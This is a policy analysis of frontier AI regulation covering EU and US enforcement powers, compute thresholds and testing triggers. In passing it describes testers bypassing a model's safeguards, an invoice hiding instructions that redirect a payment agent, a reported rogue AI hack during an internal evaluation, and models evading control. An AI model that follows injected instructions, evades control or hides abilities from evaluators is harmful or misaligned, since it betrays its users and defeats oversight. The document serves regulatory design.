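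1. It requests information. The developer must supply its documentation and anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. The request has to state its purpose, its legal basis and a deadline.
2. It evaluates the model. The Commission can do this if the documents leave doubt about compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts, and can demand access to the model and its source code.
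3. It requests corrective measures. The developer may have to comply with a neglected duty, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It imposes a fine of up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can enforce its requests by fining a developer that gives misleading information, refuses access or fails to take a requested measure. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

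Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In early December 2026, four months after the powers took effect, it was not publicly clear whether the Office had used them against any developer. The Office can hold talks and request documents in private, so outsiders may not learn of a case until it is well advanced.

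The Act is better suited to a long investigation than to an emergency. It sets no deadline for the Commission to move from one step to the next and provides no fast procedure for a general-purpose model that is about to cause harm. It also applies mainly to models that a developer places on the EU market, so lawyers can dispute how far it covers models used only by the developer's own staff.

Some of the duties are also vague, such as the duty to report incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the main guidance on which incidents developers must report comes from the Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. Neither binds companies or courts, although the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on its guidelines. A developer that disagrees with the Commission's reading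 could challenge it in court, and the duty's meaning might stay uncertain for years.

### What the American bills would allow

The American proposals differ most on whether a developer needs permission to release a model or officials must step in to stop it. The table shows who could block a model under each proposal.

| Proposal | Who can block a model | On what finding | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
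| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for willful violations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised, November 2026) | Commerce Department | The model is dangerous | — |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger | Civil penalties |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | None needed, since release requires approval | — |
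| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | The ban is automatic | The developer has not complied with the testing program | At least $1 million a day |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Contempt of court, at least |

The dashes mark penalties that Hashim and colleagues do not give in their comparison of the three newest proposals.

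The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) added a stop order to the June draft, which had given no federal agency a veto. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The secretary could also limit an order to certain users or purposes, for example by keeping a model away from the public but letting hospitals' security teams go on using it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and records that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July.

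The secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type listed in the bill, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A model that enabled ten separate attacks costing $200 million each could cause $2 billion in damage without meeting the definition.

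Under the bill, the government would learn about many moderate dangers but have clear power to act, through a stop order, only on the gravest. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm. Developers would have to report stolen weights, for example. The largest developers would also have to open their records to a licensed verification organization. If that organization recommended a correction, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, but the bill does not clearly require it to accept the recommendation.

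Unlike the July bill, Representative Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws. It is the least prescriptive of the three newest proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Representative Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July bill, has not formally joined the revised version.

The SAFE AI Act draft goes further. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, whose evaluators would work inside the companies. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities, and could require meaningful human oversight, which might allow it to ban fully automated AI research. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties and an emergency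 power for cases of "serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three but criticize its timetable, under which the emergency power would begin almost at once but most other measures would take 18 months.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a full licensing system, in which no developer could release an advanced model without approval. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023, in a framework from Blumenthal's office, that an independent body license developers of sophisticated models.

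The same two senators' 2025 bill would instead require developers to join an Energy Department testing program and hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers could not release a covered model without complying, but the bill does not appear to stop them from releasing one that tests badly. The Energy Department would use the results to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days.

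Other lawmakers have proposed powers to stop AI systems. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would combine a similar power with a legal duty of care for AI companies, but would override state AI laws.

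Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would leave the decision to a federal court. The Commerce Department would have to petition the court and make its own detailed case (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

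Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license. Developers could pay evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The department could not set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. After criticism of the draft, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

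A company that had recently lost two products to an unexplained government order had good reason to want a judge involved. But a court that must hear a contested scientific case from the beginning may not finish before the launch. The July FRONTIER Act handles this better because the secretary can act first and must then defend the order. Its main weakness is that the threshold for acting is very high. Congress could correct this by adding a power to order repairs for less extreme dangers.

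### How the US government has acted without a statute

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order also set up a clearinghouse for government and industry to work together on cybersecurity, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

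Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) identifies the legal tool as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license to export a particular product. Export rules govern transfers abroad and to foreign nationals, so they do not directly bar a company from serving Americans, but Anthropic blocked access for all users. The Cato Institute noted that the administration gave no public explanation. The models became available again on 1 July.

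The department could act this quickly because export law exempts such decisions from the usual public consultation and from most ordinary court review. Those exemptions make sense for weapons and secret technology. But when officials use them against a product the public already relies on, the developer has little chance to contest the evidence, and customers don't know when they will get the product back.

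*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) argues that the United States now has licensing in practice. The government sees models before release and has shown that it can force a withdrawal. OpenAI at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The administration has not published its framework for the reviews, so it is unclear which models the framework covers. It is also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters a great deal to AISI.

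No law requires a developer to wait for approval, and supporters of the administration can reply that the government used export controls against one company in one unusual case. But a developer that has watched a competitor lose two models will probably hesitate to launch over an official's objection. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the current approach.

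People who oppose heavy regulation also disliked the episode. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that unexplained export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models", according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. Such informal controls can delay a product as long as an open licensing system can, but they lack the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing system would have.

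The July FRONTIER Act would end this practice. Its emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to declare any other such action unenforceable. But the clause applies only when the government acts for that reason, so officials could still use export controls by citing another concern, such as a foreign rival copying the model.

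### Burden of proof and other legal limits

The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, the developer normally has to show that it deserves approval, so an untested model stays off the market. The July FRONTIER Act instead allows an untested model to go on sale unless the government can justify a stop order.

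The standard of proof can matter more than who bears the burden of proof. Suppose testers estimate a 30 percent chance that a model would give an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon. If the standard is "more likely than not", the government could not prove the model dangerous, but the developer could prove it safe, because it probably is. A legislature that finds this risk intolerable therefore needs to set a stricter standard as well as shift the burden to the developer.

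The July bill requires "adequate evidence" for a stop order but does not define the term. US government contracting rules use the same term for suspending a supplier, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts borrowed that meaning, the secretary could act on fairly limited evidence. That would suit a temporary order, but Congress should write the definition into the bill, because developers will argue for a higher standard.

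American developers could also claim that a stop order violates freedom of speech. Courts are very suspicious of "prior restraint", in which the government blocks publication instead of punishing it afterwards. thezvi's *RTFB* quotes Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, who called an earlier licensing proposal an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint".

Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that the government may have reason to regulate what code does. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Model weights are harder to defend as expression than source code because nobody can read them.

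If courts treated a release as speech, the procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law and required that the censor go to court, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt decision. Anthropic's draft meets much of that test because the government must go to court first, whereas the July FRONTIER Act leaves the developer to sue. A regulator can reduce the legal risk by basing its orders on what a model can do. An order against a model that helps people make nerve gas would be much easier to defend than one against a model whose output contains objectionable political opinions.

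Due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, normally requires notice and a hearing before the government takes away property. The Supreme Court allows exceptions in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors shut a dangerous mine immediately, partly because the owner could then seek relief and get an answer within five days. The July FRONTIER Act also lets the secretary act without notice in an emergency, but allows 30 days to decide the developer's appeal. A developer would probably argue that this is too slow for a product that earns millions of dollars a day.

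Trade secrets do not justify refusing the regulator access, but they need protection because a developer's test records and source code would be valuable to its competitors. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets given to a regulator are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. The July bill lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on company premises. It also allows redactions in published reports, provided the developer explains them, and gives officials access to the full versions of the verification organizations' reports. This is a reasonable compromise, though overuse of redactions could leave the public with very little information.

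Writing detailed rules can take longer than passing the law. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 act on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, under which the government still had not settled the definition of a reportable incident four years later. The July FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its main rules after public consultation, but agencies often miss such deadlines. Congress could avoid some of the delay by putting a usable definition in the statute and letting officials refine it later. The FRONTIER Act does this for incidents, and it lets the secretary issue a stop order before any rules are written.

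Courts reviewing a regulator's decision usually give it some leeway on technical facts. The July FRONTIER Act lets a judge overturn a final order only if it is unlawful, "arbitrary, capricious" or an abuse of discretion, so a judge who would have weighed the test results differently must still uphold a reasonable decision. Judges have more freedom in interpreting the law, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Judges would therefore decide what phrases such as "imminent" and "materially contribute" mean.

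### One stop order, from the test to the court

This example applies the July FRONTIER Act to an imaginary closed model that a very large developer plans to release on 10 March. On 1 March, a licensed verification organization finds a simple way around the model's safeguards. An amateur then uses the model to shut down the control software of a simulated power grid. The testers conclude that a real attack in winter could kill more than 50 people and that the danger is imminent.

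The organization has 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary. The secretary must consult the department's under secretary for AI security but does not have to follow the advice. On 5 March the secretary notifies the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem. If the release had been due that night, the secretary could have skipped this step with a written explanation. The developer adds a filter, and the testers get past it within a day.

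On 8 March the secretary serves a provisional order that takes effect immediately. It bans the release and lets only the staff repairing the safeguards use the model. The order must describe the danger, state what would end the restrictions, and explain any correction that would make the model acceptable. It also covers modified versions, so the developer can't avoid the order by retraining the model slightly and changing its name. Congressional committees must receive a copy within three days.

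The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing and does so on 13 March. The secretary must decide by 12 April. The secretary may choose the hearing officer, which limits the officer's independence, but the government has to show the developer all the information it relied on. The developer argues that its filter now works and that a simulated grid is easier to attack than a real one. The testers repeat the attack with the new filter and succeed in two of 20 attempts.

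The hearing officer finds the evidence adequate, and the secretary confirms the order on 12 April. The provisional order would lapse a week later, on 19 April, but the secretary replaces it on 15 April with a final order that includes written findings. The final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

If the developer had defied the order and released the model for five days, it could have owed $50 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in more than that in a day. The possibility of up to ten years in prison for anyone who willfully broke the order would probably deter the developer's managers more than the fine.

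The developer sues in the federal district court in Washington, DC, on 16 April. Until the day before, it could have brought only a constitutional claim, because the bill bars other challenges to a provisional order. It has therefore waited 38 days for ordinary court review. The judge must set a timetable by 26 April, and the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it.

In court, the developer repeats its argument about the simulation. The judge asks whether the secretary considered the objection and gave a sensible answer. The repeated tests help the government because they show the secretary did not rely only on the first result.

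The developer's better argument is that a rival's open-weight model already gives attackers the same help. The bill covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", which seems to favor the developer. But a separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model", a term that includes the rival's model. This second clause suggests that Congress did not want developers to escape the law by pointing to another dangerous model. The judge must decide how to read the two clauses together and owes the secretary no deference.

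Meanwhile, the developer can keep repairing the model and ask the secretary to lift the order. The secretary must answer within 14 days and has to lift it if the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Either side can appeal the court's judgment to the federal appeals court in Washington within 30 days. The final order expires on 14 July, possibly before the appeals court rules, and the secretary would then need new evidence to renew it.

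## Which models and uses must be tested

Lawmakers call AI "high-risk" because of either what it can do or where people use it. A frontier model can be high-risk in the first sense if it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. COMPAS, the software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, could not do that, but its errors can affect how long someone spends in prison.

A regulator therefore needs one trigger (the fact that makes a test compulsory) for models and another for uses. A law that required tests only for the most capable models would not cover COMPAS, and one that required them only for sensitive uses would miss a model that can attack power grids if its developer sold it as a writing aid.

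### Four triggers for models

| Trigger | When the regulator can know it | Dangerous models it misses | Harmless models it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Efficiently trained models | Large models with modest abilities |
| Measured ability | After training | Models whose abilities the first tests fail to reveal | Models that do better in tests than in practice |
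| Developer size | At any time | Models from small or new companies | Minor models from large companies |
| Number of users | After release | Models in internal use, or with a few malicious users | Popular models with modest abilities |

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, became the usual trigger because developers can estimate it in advance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that regulating by ability would be more direct, but governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even release. A compute threshold also spares small developers, since few companies could afford frontier training runs, and complying would take only a small part of those companies' budgets. Belfield assumed that more compute would continue to drive progress, and accepted that significant algorithmic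 improvements would weaken the case for a compute threshold.

Developer size is easy to check, but it is a better measure of whether a company can pay for a test than of how dangerous its model is. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives FRONTIER Act combines size with a compute threshold. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, and only these companies would need a licensed verification organization. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on a frontier model but had no revenue would not count as large.

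The number of users affects how much harm a fault can do. An error that occurs once in a million conversations will happen about 100 times a day in a service that handles 100 million conversations a day. But nobody can count a model's users before its release, so a user threshold works best for ordering a second, broader test as a product spreads. Under the EU's AI Act, the number of users is a supporting factor when the European Commission considers whether a model poses systemic risk. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

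### How to calculate training compute

A model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to improve it. The usual estimate is therefore:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The estimate counts only active parameters because some models use just a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3×10^11 active parameters on 5×10^13 tokens. The estimate is 6 × (3×10^11) × (5×10^13) = 9×10^25 operations, 10 percent below a threshold of 10^26. The developer could train on another 5×10^12 tokens and stay under the threshold.

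The formula covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and can also take a lot of compute. If the developer in the example spent 1.5×10^25 operations on it, the total would be 1.05×10^26, just over the threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts this later training. A law that counted only pretraining would not cover the same model, so the regulator needs a clear definition of which training counts and access to the developer's training records.

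A threshold of 10^26 training operations now misses some of the best models, even when the law counts every stage of training. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that these models included some that had set new performance records. The figure includes training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, and a commenter in the thread guesses that the largest ones used more than 10^26.

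Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms, which Belfield had said would weaken the case for compute thresholds. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials reviewing the threshold would have to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, but they could only raise it. This is a serious mistake, because such gains are a reason to lower the threshold.

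### What should back up a compute threshold

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, the level above which the EU already presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the threshold to affect his company more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, objected that Anthropic's draft bill, which uses the same figure, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

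A lower threshold also goes out of date. If developers became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3×10^25 next year and 1.1×10^25 the year after. Cutting the threshold to 10^25 would therefore keep such a model covered for only about two years, while bringing in a growing number of ordinary models.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A related measure, pretraining loss, falls as the model improves. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers this much better than compute alone because it reflects gains in efficiency. The regulator could also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

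*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss leaves out what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its o3 had 0.902, so GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. But o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index of general ability, with 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. A law that required tests only for models with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model.

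Developers could also make their models' loss look worse without giving up much revenue, since customers don't pay for low loss. Hiding an ability that customers pay for is harder. Companies measure loss on different collections of text, so a regulator would need its own secret collection to compare their models.

Measured ability is closest to what the regulator cares about, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. METR also warns that ability is getting harder to measure, a conclusion Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* after examining public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research.

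The regulator should use compute to decide which models need a short screening test, and ability to decide which need a full one. A developer would notify the regulator before any training run above 10^25 operations. When training ended, the regulator would screen the model on a standard set of tasks in areas such as hacking and biology. A model that came close to a danger level, or clearly outperformed every model already tested, would get a full test. An unusually low pretraining loss would also be a reason for a full test.

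The regulator should also be able to require testing of a model below the threshold if it gives written reasons. Similarly, the AI Act lets the Commission classify a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, and lets the developer of a model above that figure argue that it does not. The compute threshold then sets a presumption that evidence can overturn, so it does less harm if it becomes outdated.

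Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These measures describe a company's work as a whole, so they would help the regulator decide which companies to inspect more often, but they cannot show that a particular model is dangerous.

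### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The AI Act classifies a system by the purpose that its maker, or "provider", gives it. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as many medical devices and machines. Systems intended for certain uses in eight areas are also high-risk:

- biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces
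- critical infrastructure, such as electricity and road traffic
- education, including admissions and exams
- employment, including recruitment and dismissal
- essential services, including credit scores, welfare benefits and emergency calls
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

A system in one of these areas can be exempt from the label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their characteristics or behavior. The provider decides whether its system qualifies and must document the reasons.

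In seven of the eight areas, the provider also assesses for itself whether the system complies with the Act. It checks its risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and arrangements for human oversight, then signs a declaration. For biometrics, the provider can do this only if it follows recognized standards in full. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organization that a government has authorized to check products. AI in regulated products normally goes through the outside check that the product already needed. High-risk systems in Europe therefore often go on sale without an independent test.

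The rules for the eight areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's digital omnibus amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, mainly because the technical standards were late. Companies got clearer rules to work towards, but people who apply for jobs or loans will wait another 16 months for the protection. Systems already on the market when the rules begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to launch early.

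### A hiring tool, a clinical adviser and an agent with a bank account

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The AI Act clearly covers it, because filtering applications is on its list of high-risk uses and ranking people by their likely performance involves profiling. Listing this use makes sense because even a simple program can unfairly reject thousands of people. However, the provider tests its own tool, so the regulator could add random checks by outside testers, who might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's name.

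A clinical adviser that suggests treatments is harder to classify. Healthcare is not one of the eight areas, although systems that sort emergency patients by urgency are on the list. The adviser is high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside check, as software that informs treatment decisions usually does. But a general chatbot may give the same advice without counting as a medical device, because its maker never intended it for medical use. A better trigger for testing would also depend on how people use a product. If a developer's records show that a million people a month ask its chatbot about drug doses, the regulator should be able to require a test of those answers.

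The third system is a general agent that a customer connects to a bank account to pay bills. The list covers credit scores but not payments, so the agent would probably not count as high-risk, even though it could empty the account. Instructions hidden in an invoice could lead the agent to send money to a thief. Banking law gives customers some protection, but it generally assumes that a person approves each payment.

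No list of sectors will deal well with general agents, because the same agent can pay bills and apply for jobs. The law could instead base the testing requirement on an agent's permissions, for example by requiring a test before a company offers the public an agent that can spend money, sign contracts or delete records without a person's approval. A company could avoid the full test by limiting the agent to small payments that the bank can reverse, which would make the product safer without a regulator having to examine it.

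### Internal use before release

A developer's strongest model is often one that the public cannot use. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's data include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on the company's ability index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2. The company was already using the November model internally, but a rule that required testing only at release would not have covered it.

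The summer's attack on Hugging Face happened at an even earlier stage, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in Senate Bill 53. It was reportable under the EU's AI Act, as Herbosch (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

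McCandlish blames California's gap on its reliance on a threshold of 10^26 operations. A lower threshold might not have closed the gap, because the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

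The regulator should inspect the testing environment before a developer first lets a new frontier model run code or use other tools, even in an evaluation. Inspectors need to know only whether the model could reach the internet, not what it can do. Once the main training run ends, testers should start testing the model itself, and they must finish before staff or other AI systems use it for real work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a similar pause of some days before a company uses a new model in AI research.

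The FRONTIER Act is weaker on this point. It would require large developers to send officials a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, so a model could do three months of research before officials read about it. But developers save many versions of a model during training, and fully testing each one would be pointless. The regulator should test a new version only if it scores well above the last one tested.

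### Updates that change abilities or safeguards

An update can make a model much more capable with little change to its pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. An update can also make a model more dangerous without any new training. For example, relaxing the filter that blocks questions about explosives changes neither the model's training compute nor its score on the index.

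The law therefore needs separate triggers for abilities and safeguards. A new test should start when a developer plans to release a version that scores a set amount above the last tested version, adds tools, or removes or weakens a safeguard. The comparison must be with the last *tested* version because small gains add up. If the limit is five points, ten updates of two points each would add 20 points without any single update crossing it.

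The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in deployment that makes a risk assessment necessary. This definition is partly circular, because the developer must judge the risk to decide whether it has to assess it. The bill leaves the detailed criteria to officials. The AI Act usefully lets providers of high-risk systems describe planned changes in their first assessment, and those changes don't require another one. Security fixes should get similar treatment, because delaying them would leave users exposed.

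When another company modifies a general-purpose model, Commission guidelines treat that company as the model's new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the earlier calculation, that would be 3×10^25 operations. This threshold is a reasonable way to spare small firms paperwork, but it detects danger poorly because a company can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that compute.

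### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, so the developer's decision to publish the weights must trigger the test, and publication must wait for the result. The FRONTIER Act rightly treats releasing weights as a substantial modification, but it allows the developer to publish its risk report at the same time as the model. By the time officials had read the report, thousands of people could have copies of the model.

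If a model passed testing as a closed product, the regulator should test it again before the developer publishes the weights. The earlier result may have depended on filters and account checks on the company's own computers, which don't apply to downloaded copies. People who download the model can also retrain it to stop it refusing harmful requests. Testers should retrain it in the same way and measure what it can do without its safeguards.

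This is a demanding standard, and open models have benefits. Hospitals can run them without sending patients' records to another company, and independent researchers can study how they work. The regulator should therefore consider how much danger a release would add beyond that of the open models already available. If a foreign developer publishes an untested model, the regulator should start testing it the same day. The regulator cannot withdraw the model, but it can warn hospitals and banks about new methods of attack.

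### Missed dangers and unnecessary tests

The right trigger for testing depends on how the harm from missing a dangerous model compares with the cost of testing harmless ones. Suppose 100 new models a year exceed 10^25 operations and 15 of them exceed 10^26. Five of the 100 are dangerous, including three of the 15 largest. A full test costs £1 million.

With a threshold of 10^26, the regulator spends £15 million and finds three dangerous models. If it lowers the threshold to 10^25 and fully tests everything, it spends £100 million and finds all five. The two additional models cost £85 million to find, or £42.5 million each. That is worthwhile if each had a 5 percent chance of causing £1 billion in damage, an expected loss of £50 million, but not if the chance was 1 percent, which makes the expected loss £10 million.

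Screening the models first makes the lower threshold less expensive. If a short test costs £50,000 per model and 20 of the 100 models, including all five dangerous ones, go on to a full test, the total is £25 million. Finding the two additional dangerous models then costs £5 million each, so the lower threshold pays for itself even at 1 percent. If the short test misses one of those two, finding the other costs £10 million and the lower threshold only breaks even. These figures are invented, but they show why the quality of the screening matters more than the exact compute threshold.

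Unnecessary tests can also make the regulator miss dangers. If AISI's 100 or so specialists had to test 100 models a year, each model would get about one year of one specialist's time. With 20 models, each would get five times as much.

A fixed charge for each test, like a flat levy, burdens small developers most, but few of them are likely to train a model near 10^25 operations today. Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10^26-operation model (quoted in Willison, 2025). Training costs are falling, however, so Sacks's concern will become more reasonable with time.

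The law should require testing of small developers' models, because a small company can also build a dangerous model, but it should not make those developers pay for the tests. The levy on large developers could cover the cost. A start-up that builds on another company's model should be able to rely on that company's test results and test only what it has changed. For hiring tools and similar uses, where most of the cost is paperwork, the AI Act already lets small companies submit simpler documentation.

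Regulators will hear much more about unnecessary tests than about dangerous models they failed to test. Developers will complain at once when testing delays the release of a harmless model, but an untested dangerous model may go unnoticed until it causes harm. To correct for this, the regulator could test ten randomly chosen models below the testing threshold each year, at its own expense. If one turned out to be dangerous, that would be good evidence that the threshold was too high.

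## Permanent experts and on-call teams

A law that makes a test compulsory achieves little unless qualified people are available to carry it out. A regulator can employ testers permanently, call them in when a case arises, or do both. Permanent staff know the tools and remember earlier cases, but few countries could hire a specialist in every danger a model might pose, or keep each one busy all year.

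### The skills a test needs

Suppose a developer submits a model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Biologists write the test questions and judge the answers, because an answer can sound expert and still fail in a laboratory. Machine learning engineers give the model good tools and instructions so that the tests measure its full ability, and retrain it if its refusals prevent this. Cybersecurity specialists keep the model inside the test environment, and in other cases measure how well other models can hack. Statisticians work out how many attempts the testers need. Lawyers confirm that the team has a right to the records it requests and that its evidence will satisfy a court.

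Testing an AI system for a particular use also requires someone who knows the field. An engineer might not notice that a summary of prescribing guidance had left out an important dose, but a pharmacist would.

The regulator should employ its machine learning engineers, cybersecurity specialists, statisticians and lawyers permanently, because nearly every test needs them and their tools take months to build. It also needs a few permanent biologists and chemists who can recognize a worrying result and know whom to call. Narrower specialists can be on call, since an expert on one family of viruses, for example, might have two weeks of work a year. Sector regulators can lend others, such as a pharmacist or a mortgage specialist.

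Permanent experts can also brief policymakers between tests, which a professor who joins for one test a year could not do. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says policymakers get few briefings on frontier AI because the government has too few experts to prepare them. This leaves important questions unanswered, such as whether AI systems already running on classified government networks have weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

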